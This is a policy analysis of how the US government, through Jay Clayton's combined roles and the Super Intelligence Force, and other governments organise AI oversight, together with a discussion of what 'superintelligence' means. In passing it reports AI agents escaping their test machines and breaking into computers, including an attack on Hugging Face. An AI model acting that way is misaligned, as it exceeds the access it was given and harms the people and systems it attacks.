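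At his confirmation hearing in July, Clayton called AI a "game changer" and said it was both an opportunity and a threat that the government had to get its arms around, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). He now expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries", and has pointed to how the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk.

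That comparison is weaker than he seems to think. Bank supervisors do spend much of their time in dialogue with banks, but the banks know that Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to order them to change their practices. Clayton would be holding similar conversations without the legal authority that makes banks take them seriously.

Kupor and other officials have a partial answer. They say outside audits and direct reports to company boards make securities law relevant. If a company assured investors that its agents could not leave their test machines after an auditor had told the board that they could, the SEC or shareholders could sue over the false statement. This would give executives a reason to be careful about what they promise. But securities law punishes companies for misleading investors, not for building dangerous models, so a company that described its poor controls honestly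 would have little to fear from it.

### A czar who is also intelligence chief

Clayton has a legal standing that Sacks lacked. By law, the DNI has access to all national intelligence unless the president directs otherwise. Clayton can therefore read what US agencies learn about Chinese AI laboratories or foreign attempts to steal American models, and ask the agencies to find out more. The DNI also testifies regularly to the intelligence committees of Congress, where members can ask about AI, whereas Sacks never had to testify to them. Clayton could still refuse to discuss the advice he gives Trump as czar, and his two roles will be hard to separate in a hearing.

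Clayton cannot simply order the intelligence agencies to collect information on American AI companies. Executive Order 12333, which Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 and later presidents amended, restricts what the agencies may collect, keep and share about "US persons", a term that covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States. The agencies can handle such information only for permitted purposes and under procedures that the attorney general has approved. The CIA has no police or subpoena powers.

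The order allows an agency to collect information about a company that consents, so OpenAI could tell Clayton's office about its own security failures. But a report on a jailbreak might contain conversations with American customers who never agreed to share them with an intelligence agency. It would be safer to send such reports first to a civilian agency, which could pass on only what matters for intelligence. In its account of the first meeting, the White House described the recipient of notifications only as "the government".

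Secrecy could also keep Clayton from warning AI companies. If the NSA learned that a foreign spy service had infiltrated a company, he would be among the first to know, but he might be unable to tell its engineers because they had no security clearance. He could ask the agencies to declassify enough for a warning, but that takes time and may expose the source.

A less obvious problem with combining the two jobs is that it could make the intelligence itself harder to trust. Congress required that national intelligence be objective and independent of political considerations, and placed the DNI outside the Executive Office of the President, the group of White House offices that help the president make policy. As czar, Clayton argues for a policy that the United States must be first, while as DNI he oversees the analysts who estimate how close China is. If they concluded that China was years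 behind, they would weaken their own boss's case for hurrying. Clayton might well pass on such a finding faithfully, but outsiders would have less reason to trust an alarming estimate of Chinese progress from an office whose head is publicly committed to the race.

### The cyber director's office

In November Clayton also temporarily took charge of the Office of the National Cyber Director, so he now has three jobs that bear on AI. Unlike the czar title, the cyber post comes with a staff and a statutory role in budgets. In October the White House had put Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the cyber director, jointly in charge of carrying out the Accord. Clayton now heads both offices, which ends that arrangement.

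This has advantages in an emergency. After another break-in like the one at Hugging Face, one official could ask the intelligence agencies who was behind it and coordinate the civilian defence, without first settling which office was in charge.

But the two offices' interests can conflict. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep a software flaw secret so they can use it against foreign targets, while a cyber director would usually prefer to have it fixed. The government has an established process for weighing these cases, and it works best when each side has a senior advocate. The July agents found several unknown flaws within days, so these decisions will probably become more frequent. Federal law generally limits an acting official to about seven months in a vacant Senate-confirmed post, or longer while a nomination is pending, so the arrangement should be temporary.

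### The FTC chairman's two roles

Ferguson helps lead the SIF, which is consulting AI companies about voluntary cooperation, while his agency, the FTC, is investigating some of them and may later sue. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September, four days before Trump announced the SIF's leaders, that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Clayton has since told CNBC that any enforcement over AI wrongdoing would go through the FTC or the Justice Department.

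This conflict is between public duties and does not imply that Ferguson profits from it. Officials often hold both kinds of role, and the SIF needs somebody who knows what consumer law already forbids. The FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company publicly promised outside audits and did not carry them out, the FTC could call the promise deceptive, which would give a voluntary pledge some legal force.

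A company's lawyers will hesitate to let engineers describe a near miss to Michael's reporting committee if Ferguson might hear of it and ask for the documents the next day. The FTC Act restricts how the agency shares material it has obtained by compulsion, but gives much less protection to what Ferguson hears at a SIF meeting. The SIF could reduce the problem by agreeing that the FTC would not use voluntary incident reports as evidence, as aviation regulators do with some pilot reports. The agreement would have to exclude crimes and deliberate concealment.

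Ferguson may also face political pressure. On the SIF, he works on a policy of American leadership in AI and answers to Trump and Wiles. At the FTC, he has to decide whether a leading American company broke the law. A harsh decision might look like punishment for a company that had fallen out with the White House, and a lenient one might look like a favour to a signatory of the Accord. Courts have disqualified FTC officials who appeared to have prejudged a case, but that rule applies when commissioners act as judges in the agency's own proceedings, not when they make an ordinary decision to drop an investigation. Ferguson could step back from cases involving the Accord's signatories, but then the chairman of the SIF's enforcement committee could not act against the most important companies.

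### The Justice Department's task force

The Justice Department has set up a task force of its own with a confusingly similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, or DOJ-SITF. Attorney General Todd Blanche created it in a memo dated 13 October, two days before the SIF's first meeting, and the department announced it on 5 November. The National Law Review sets out its six functions:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
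- preventing different offices from getting in the way of one another's investigations and cases;
- recommending which kinds of case should come first;
- acting as the department's main point of contact with the SIF and, where appropriate, with other agencies;
- taking over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinating the civil suits that the department itself brings;
- writing guidance on prosecuting AI-related offences and on judging companies' compliance efforts, and advising on proposed laws and regulations.

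Trump's December 2025 order called for the earlier task force, a team of lawyers who would challenge state AI laws. It was formed in January, when Pam Bondi was attorney general. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new body has inherited the earlier one's staff and open matters. The same group will therefore help both to prosecute people who misuse AI and to challenge state rules that might have prevented some of the misuse.

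Blanche can co-chair the group himself or leave it to his two designees, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, an associate deputy attorney general. The FBI and the department's national security, criminal, civil, antitrust and fraud divisions send representatives. Unlike the SIF, the group draws its members from a department that can already bring charges, so it has less need of new powers.

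The task force's most important tool may be a notification rule. When the task force asks, prosecutors should inform it before they open an investigation involving AI, and again before they file charges or settle. ExecutiveGov reports that the process is not supposed to slow cases down and that prosecutors can skip it in an emergency, such as when evidence might disappear. The National Law Review finds no separate approval requirement but still expects delays. It also points out that defence lawyers gain another place to argue their clients' cases.

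Some central notice makes sense because otherwise prosecutors in California and New York could investigate the same AI agent without knowing about each other, or take incompatible positions on who is responsible for its actions. But the group that receives the notice is also the department's link to the SIF, which reports to the White House. If prosecutors were considering charges against one of the companies behind the Accord, the SIF might learn of it early. The department has traditionally limited contact with the White House about individual cases for this reason, but those limits are largely policies that an administration can change.

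### Supporters and critics

The best argument for the SIF is that federal work on AI was scattered before it existed. A chair with access to Trump and Wiles can settle quarrels like the one between Bessent and Cairncross. Curi reports that Clayton is expected to bring the group together much as he does the intelligence agencies. Kupor adds that a fixed law could be out of date almost as soon as Congress passed it. He is right that AI moves faster than Congress, but Congress could set a general duty by law, such as reporting serious incidents, and let an agency update the details.

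Critics object that the SIF cannot compel anyone to act. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that it has no statutory authority. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Several influential Republican senators heard nothing about the launch beforehand, according to POLITICO reporting relayed by UA.News, although any lasting law would need support in the Senate.

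The White House has not disclosed a budget for the SIF either. This may mean that members use their own agencies' staff. Congress has for years barred agencies from pooling money for joint bodies that it has not approved, so a large independent staff would be difficult to pay for. Without a large staff of its own, the SIF could hold meetings and write a report, but it could hardly test models or check hundreds of incident reports, and would have to leave that work to agencies such as CAISI.

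The SIF is due to expire in February, long before the next president takes office. Who will do its work after that is a more pressing question than whether the next president could abolish it, which critics also complain about. Wiles could extend the term, which would postpone the problem, or move the work to an agency with permanent staff, which would last longer if Congress funded it. Kupor has suggested that the group may recommend dividing AI regulation among several federal agencies. That could be a sensible division of labour, but it would return much of the work to the offices the SIF was supposed to bring together.

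## How other governments assign responsibility for AI

Most of the six governments described here make a prime minister, a minister or an office that deals with technology and the economy responsible for AI. None has put its intelligence chief in charge, as the United States has. The six differ more in their power over companies than in who is responsible. EU and Chinese officials can order a company to change or withdraw an AI product, while British, Canadian and Japanese officials mostly have to ask.

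### The United Kingdom

Rishi Sunak created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in 2023, and it ran British AI policy for three years. Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026 and broke it up within days. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, research and support for new industries went to an enlarged business department, and telecoms and online safety went to the culture department. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

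The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the creation of DSIT a rare reorganisation with a clear logic, because it brought related subjects together in one department. Burnham's change puts AI closer to the prime minister, but the officials who fund AI research, police online harms and plan AI strategy now work in three departments.

A new AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office directs the strategy. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it and Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs it. Vallance reports to Burnham, and the Taskforce reports to Narayan and Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. It isn't clear whose view would prevail if Vallance and Narayan disagreed. Narayan is the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to The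 Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government* reports that he holds his post jointly in the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Ministers modelled the Taskforce on the unit that bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and originally gave it an economic remit, to improve public services and raise growth. No statute created it. A British prime minister can reorganise departments without an act of Parliament, so Burnham's successor could close the Taskforce as quickly as Burnham closed DSIT.

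Britain's closest equivalent to a US AI czar is the prime minister's adviser on AI. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the previous government's plan for AI and growth and advised on it until the summer of 2025. His successor, Jade Leung, was also AISI's chief technology officer and worked on testing dangerous models. She gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office promised a new adviser "in due course" and named Leung the Taskforce's security adviser.

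On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, the subject of 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Such a committee's decisions bind every minister, so it has more power within government than the SIF in Washington, but no more power over companies.

### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Sunak launched AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said the new name was closer to what most people would expect such an institute to do.

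Some of the institute's work changed. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a team on criminal misuse, run with the interior ministry, that would work on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. It also promised closer work with the defence ministry's laboratory and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its research on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control.

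Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That was mostly true of its tests of frontier models, but less true of its work on discrimination by AI. The announcement came days after Britain and the United States declined to sign the final declaration of a summit in Paris. The Trump administration disliked talk of AI safety, which probably influenced the new name.

The institute still warns about loss of control. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, which the government published the next day. The institute wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. It believed that AI could advance faster than people's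 ability to oversee it, but said it was "highly uncertain" about this.

AISI's weakness is that companies can refuse to let it test their models. In September LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. A voluntary tester may learn more from a friendly company than an inspector would, since engineers talk more freely to people who cannot fine them. But a company can withhold the model that most needs testing, and a British minister has no legal means of getting it.

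### The call for a single British regulator

On 14 September 2026 the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group from both chambers, asked for an AI bill and a single independent AI regulator. British laws apply to AI mainly when somebody uses it, so the user is responsible instead of the designer. No regulator can test a system before release or block its release, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. The proposed regulator would write codes of practice, require companies to be open about their systems and punish those that broke the rules. Some high-risk systems would need approval in advance.

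Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the development of very powerful AI, including superintelligence, among the committee's proposed prohibitions, with the details left to a public consultation. Such a ban would go well beyond anything the British government has proposed.

Ministers prefer to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields, with AISI's help. In evidence published by UK Parliament, Narayan told the committee in February that AISI gives regulators a deeper understanding of models before release and often talks to Ofcom, the regulator for broadcasting and online safety. Mondaq reports that the data protection regulator told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation". But Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big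 Brother Watch, had criticised the government's outlook as too optimistic and commercial.

The committee is right that there is a gap before release. Ofcom can act on what a chatbot shows to children and the data protection regulator on what it does with personal data, but neither is responsible for deciding whether a model is too good at hacking to go on sale. It is less clear that the body filling this gap should also hear complaints about automated decisions on welfare or hiring, because the two jobs call for different staff. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market but could not stop a company from training it in California.

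The government had not committed to any of this by its deadline for replying, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. It is moving faster on cybersecurity, where 10 Downing Street says it will pass a bill requiring operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and extending the rules to data centres. But the bill covers the organisations that are attacked, and would not make AISI's tests compulsory.

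Britain has one hard security power over AI companies. Under a 2021 law, ministers can block a takeover that threatens national security, and buyers must notify the government of many deals involving AI firms. In July Burnham moved the unit that screens these deals from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

### China

China has no AI czar. The Communist Party sets the direction, the State Council (the country's cabinet) turns it into plans, and the internet regulator decides which chatbots the public may use. The Party can overrule the other two.

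The Chinese Communist Party created its Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 to bring strategic decisions about research under its own control. The science ministry serves as the commission's office. State media have identified Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier and one of the seven men on the Party's top committee, as its head. The commission publishes little about its meetings, so outsiders cannot tell which AI decisions it has made. It is based on a Party decision rather than a statute, but it still has power because ministries and state laboratories have to follow the Party's instructions. Whether a post has a basis in statute, as Americans ask of their own posts, is therefore a poor guide to power in China.

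The State Council's work on AI is mainly economic. Its 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it launched a programme called "AI Plus" to spread the technology through industry, science and public services, with a target of more than 70% take-up of smart devices and AI agents by 2027. The state planning commission, an economic body, coordinates the programme.

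The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has the clearest powers over companies. It is both a state agency and a Party office, with the same staff under two names, and Xi Jinping chairs the Party commission above it. In 2023 the CAC and six other bodies, including the police ministry, issued rules for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. A company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a service that could influence opinion.

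In practice, the company tests its own model and gives the results to the regulator, which can ask for changes or run its own tests. Technical guidance from February 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and acceptable answers to at least 90% of the questions sampled. Many of the risks it lists concern politics, such as content that endangers the state or the socialist system. By the end of 2024, the CAC had registered 302 services. It can order a company to suspend a service that breaks the rules, and it can have foreign services blocked.

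Unlike Britain, China has a regulator that can keep a model from the public. But the rules it enforces do not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's agents in the July case were running inside the company's own tests, so a similar case in China would have fallen under general cybersecurity law. Since November 2025, that law has required most companies to report a serious incident to the authorities within four hours.

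Chinese leaders usually speak of development and security together. Xi said in 2016 that development requires security and also guarantees it. At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, he said the technology brings unprecedented opportunities and risks, and called for systems to monitor it, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies. The 2023 rules commit the state to giving the two aims equal weight. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 does the same in a single article, which covers both support for research and computing power and closer supervision of risks.

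The formula is too general for predicting what officials will do. The CAC softened its 2023 rules between the draft and the final version, apparently to help companies, but it kept the political limits on content. The formula is also hard to translate because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". When Xi asks for AI to be *anquan*, he could mean that engineers should be able to control it, that foreigners should not be able to sabotage it, or that it should not threaten the Party, and most likely he means all three. China's nearest counterpart to AISI is the AI Safety and Development Association, a network of research institutes launched in February 2025, which has no regulatory powers.

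### The EU, Canada, Japan and the United Arab Emirates

The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission's department for digital policy. The Commission created it by its own decision in early 2024, but its powers come from the AI Act, which became law the same year. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and fine the developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The act does not cover AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of member states.

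Canada has had a minister for AI since May 2025, when Prime Minister Mark Carney gave the new post to Evan Solomon, a former journalist. The Straits Times counts this post and a French one as forerunners of Narayan's. Solomon works with the industry department and said early on that he would put AI adoption ahead of regulation. Canada had no general AI law when he took office, because the previous government's bill had lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. Canada's AI safety institute is a research body in the same department.

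In May 2025 Japan passed an AI law that created a headquarters in the Cabinet, chaired by the prime minister and with every minister as a member. The law's main purpose is to promote AI research and use. It lets the government investigate harmful cases and give companies guidance. Companies are asked to cooperate, but the law contains no penalties. In October 2025 the government gave the AI portfolio to Kimi Onoda, who was also the minister for economic security.

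The United Arab Emirates appointed the world's first AI minister, Omar Al Olama, in October 2017, and later added the digital economy to his title. He promotes adoption and represents the country abroad. Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates, makes the larger decisions about money and chips. It created an AI council under its own law in January 2024. The council's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the president's brother, who is also the national security adviser and chairman of G42, the country's leading AI company.

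### What the comparison shows

| Government | Who leads | Basis of the post | Main concern | Power over AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Director of National Intelligence, as AI czar | Appointment | Security | None as czar |
| United Kingdom | Prime minister and AI minister | Appointment | Growth and public services, with a security institute | AISI tests only with a company's consent |
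| China | Party leadership and State Council, with the CAC as regulator | Party decisions and statute | Development and security | Can refuse or suspend public services |
| European Union | AI Office | Statute | Safe products in a single market | Documents, tests, fines and withdrawal |
| Canada | AI minister | Appointment | Economy | No general power on taking office |
| Japan | Headquarters under the prime minister | Statute | Research and the economy | Investigation and guidance, no penalties |
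| United Arab Emirates | AI minister, and Abu Dhabi's AI council | Appointment, and an Abu Dhabi law | Economy and investment | Mostly informal, through state-backed companies |

Clayton's appointment is unusual in this group. Tahnoun's role is the most similar, but he oversees security policy as a whole and has direct power over a leading AI company, which no American official has. Security agencies in other countries also help with AI, but as one of several participants and under someone else's lead. Britain's cyber agency works with AISI, and China's police ministry helped write the rules for chatbots.

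Among these governments, security officials are not stricter with AI companies than economic officials are. The EU's office, part of a department that promotes digital business, has the widest formal powers over frontier models of any body in the table. The United States chose an intelligence chief, who relies on voluntary promises. China's regulator is strict, but it began by policing the internet and is stricter about political content than about dangerous capabilities.

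Britain's government changed its tone on AI, but the same ministers stayed in the same posts. In July, Burnham's Taskforce focused mainly on growth. By the end of November, he was warning of a "dangerous tipping point" and wanted an international agreement to keep AI under human control. Between those dates, AISI wrote its letter and the work and pensions department suffered a cyberattack that Burnham thought AI had assisted.

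A legal basis matters more for what a government can compel, but it doesn't guarantee the power to enforce. Japan's headquarters, for example, is backed by a statute that carries no penalties. Seven governments are also too few to show why policies differ. The United States is home to most of the leading AI companies and would bear much of the cost of strict rules, while the EU regulates companies that are mostly foreign. That difference could have led to different policies even if both had given the job to the same kind of official.

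## What the word superintelligence covers

Researchers use "superintelligence" for an AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost every kind of thinking. No company has shown that it has built one. The US government's term, "Super Intelligence" or SI, covers all AI, including the software that banks have used for years to score loan applications. The two terms differ in print by a space and two capital letters but sound the same in speech, so it can be hard to tell which meaning an official such as Clayton intends.

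### The research meaning

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. People would then never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

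Good's argument assumes that improvements do not become much harder to find. Suppose each new machine did research twice as fast as the last, but each improvement took four times as much work as the one before. Each generation would then take twice as long as the last. His definition does not depend on the explosion, though, because a machine could surpass everybody at everything and still improve slowly.

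The most cited definition today comes from *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. It describes an intellect that greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest. "Greatly" excludes a system that is only slightly better than people, and "virtually all" excludes a specialist. Bostrom's example is a chess program, which is not superintelligent however well it plays. The definition covers only performance, not how the system works or whether it is conscious.

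Bostrom also described three forms superintelligence could take. The first would think much as a person does but far faster, the second would think better, and the third would consist of many lesser minds that together vastly outperform anything that exists today. The third form has to excel across many general fields, so the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July 2026 don't qualify. They worked together, but their strength was breaking into computers.

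Bostrom's definition is vague about which humans to compare the machine with. Good had in mind the cleverest individual. A system that beat every individual engineer might still lose to a company of 10,000 engineers, and it is unclear under Bostrom's definition whether that system would count as superintelligent.

### AGI, frontier AI and superhuman skill

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI about as capable as people across most tasks, though there is no agreed definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. That is a demanding definition, but it does not include "greatly" or "virtually all".

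*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, puts these ideas on one scale, rating systems separately for how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, gets the top rating for performance but counts as narrow. The paper reserves the term "artificial superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms all humans.

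"Frontier AI" refers to the most capable AI at a given time, whatever its level of ability. The best model of 2023 no longer qualifies. If a company built a superintelligence tomorrow, it would also be frontier AI.

### The renaming order

The White House's renaming order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), is Executive Order 14434. It appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 2 October, according to the law firm summary *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026). In the text reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, Trump justifies the renaming by saying that today's frontier systems far exceed what scientists imagined when they named the field seventy years ago.

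Agencies must use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and "will not acknowledge" the old ones in any applicable setting. They do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants. Arnold & Porter finds no penalties in the order. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, has already posted a notice that it is changing its language.

Trump justifies the new name by praising frontier systems, but the order then gives SI the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. Congress wrote that definition in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. As Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* shows, Trump's AI order of January 2025 used it as well. It covers a system that:

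- runs on a machine;
- can make predictions, recommendations or decisions;
- can do so for a given set of objectives that humans define;
- influences a real or virtual environment by doing so.

The system must also perceive its environment using inputs from machines and people, turn these perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to work out options for information or action.

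The definition sets no minimum level of ability. Its wording closely follows one that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019. The OECD revised its definition in 2023 to mention content and allow for unstated objectives, but the American statute keeps the older language. A chatbot writing a poem probably still qualifies, since a language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text.

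The definition may change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legal wording that reflects the abilities Trump praised. He also had to advise whether the new wording should replace the existing definition of AI and which other laws would need amending. The order does not require anyone to publish the proposal, and none seems to have been published by early December.

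Only Congress can adopt it. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*, published on Mondaq, the law firm Wiley expects any changes to affect the 2020 act, the CHIPS and Science Act and the laws behind federal AI research and standards. A definition limited to frontier systems would fit the name better. But if Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with the narrower term throughout federal law, laws meant for ordinary AI would stop covering it.

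### Three systems under both definitions

Suppose a bank fits a statistical model to the records of 50,000 past loans. The program reads a new application, estimates a 6% chance of default and recommends approval. It meets the legal definition of SI because the bank set its objective, its prediction and recommendation led to a change in the applicant's bank balance, and it used a model built through automated analysis to propose an action. But it can only score loans, so it is nowhere near superintelligence.

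A simpler program might fall outside both definitions. If a manager had typed in a rule to refuse anyone earning under $30,000, the program would have no model produced by automated analysis and probably would not be SI.

A current frontier model easily qualifies as SI. It pursues objectives that people give it, and its decisions can affect real computers, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. In hacking, the best models now do things that few human experts could. But the investigators of that attack used AI agents to read much of the evidence and found them often unreliable at it. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense should be far better than people at nearly everything, including reading logs. Current models fall short of that level, but researchers disagree about how far. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) puts them "nowhere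 near" it, which is a more confident claim than the evidence supports.

A system far better than all human experts at every mental task, including science, strategy and persuasion, would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition and SI by the order's. It would probably still be SI if it later pursued goals that nobody had given it, because the statute requires a system to be able to work towards human-defined objectives, whether or not it does so.

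| System | SI under the order? | Superintelligence in research usage? |
|---|---|---|
| Loan-scoring program | Yes, if automated analysis produced its model | No, it does one task |
| Current frontier model | Yes | No, it is excellent at some tasks and unreliable at others |
| Hypothetical system far better than all human experts | Yes | Yes |

The official term therefore does not distinguish between these systems, so policy statements that use it can be ambiguous. According to Mondaq, Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council on 23 September that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back SI. A diplomat might agree if SI meant loan software but be alarmed if it meant a machine that outthinks everyone.

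### What Clayton meant on CNBC

Clayton's statement that "super intelligence is a national security issue" could likewise refer to all AI, to today's frontier models, or to a future superintelligence. If he meant all AI, the bank's loan program is a security issue too. If he meant frontier models, he was referring to problems like hacking and espionage, for which there is already evidence. If he meant a future superintelligence, the main question is whether anyone could control it and, if so, who would.

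He made the remark while rejecting a pause, Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports. He was speaking on CNBC's *Squawk Box* on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the renaming order. KUNR quotes him on backing away while other countries went ahead: "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy."

In the same interview he said the country already had consumer-protection and product-liability laws, and the Justice Department and other agencies, to deal with harm from AI. He compared the government's role in AI to its role in aviation, where it had promoted both the industry and its safety, and to the work of the SEC during his time there, which had helped companies raise money while protecting investors.

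He most likely meant frontier models and the next few generations of them, since nobody in the argument over a pause wants to stop banks from scoring loans with AI. He probably did not mean Bostrom's superintelligence either, because product-liability law, which lets injured people sue a manufacturer, would be a strange remedy for a machine that no one could control. He used national security as a reason to keep building, pointed to ordinary law for the harms, and did not ask for emergency powers. Aviation is an awkward precedent for that position, since federal law has required pilots to be licensed and aircraft to be inspected since 1926.

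Most of what he said in October fits the same reading, because it concerned problems with AI that exists now. On 16 October he told CNBC that SI "amplifies" existing cyber threats to water, electricity and defence, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*. He named China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors with serious technical ability, and warned that people could misuse open-source models, which anyone can download. The next day, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible".

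After the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national accused of hiding a recording device in a company meeting room, Clayton said the case showed why "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage*). He did not claim that a foreign state was behind the device. His remark is harder to place because he did not say what would count as winning. Staying ahead in frontier models has no end point at which a country could win. If winning means reaching superintelligence, then whether the winner could control it matters at least as much as who gets there first.

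Reporters' spelling makes this worse. Asianet Newsable quotes Clayton as saying "Superintelligence amplifies those", with "superintelligence" written as one word. A reader who knew the term from Bostrom could reasonably conclude that the head of US intelligence thinks a superintelligent machine already exists.

### Definitions in Congress

Bills that single out superintelligence use a definition closer to the research meaning, but with a different threshold. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, a system counts as superintelligence only if it can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds humans at most tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that escape human control. Matching people at most tasks is roughly what others call AGI, so the bill could classify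 a system as superintelligence well before Bostrom would.

Two companion bills, S. 5493 from Senator Bernie Sanders and H.R. 10538 from Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence. They would also pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, according to Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Operations are the calculations a computer performs during training. A company can estimate their number in advance, which makes the threshold practical for a law, but the number is a weak guide to what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose systemic risks. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above the threshold, so the pause would cover many models that nobody considers superintelligent.

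A ban on superintelligence has to depend on what a system can do, which is much harder to judge before anyone has built it. If Congress also adopted SI as the legal name for all AI, the drafters would need to define the banned category very carefully, or a careless reader might think the ban covered credit scoring. All three bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

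### How people received the new name

Journalists mostly treated the change as marketing. A week before the order, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described it as an attempt to rebrand AI with "an existing term of art". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) opened with the headline "First a gulf, then a lake, now a technology", a reference to Trump's habit of renaming things, such as the Gulf of Mexico. Tom's Hardware reports that Trump told reporters he preferred "super" because "the other word is a fake word".

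Hindustan Times links the name change to AI's unpopularity, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The new name seems unlikely to help, because it doesn't address people's worries about electricity bills, and campaigners already use "superintelligence" for the system they fear most.

The word "superintelligence" also translates badly into Chinese, which has separate terms for artificial intelligence (*rengong zhineng*) and superintelligence (*chaoji zhineng*). If an American statement uses the English word to refer to ordinary software, a literal translation could sound like a remark about a machine that surpasses humanity.

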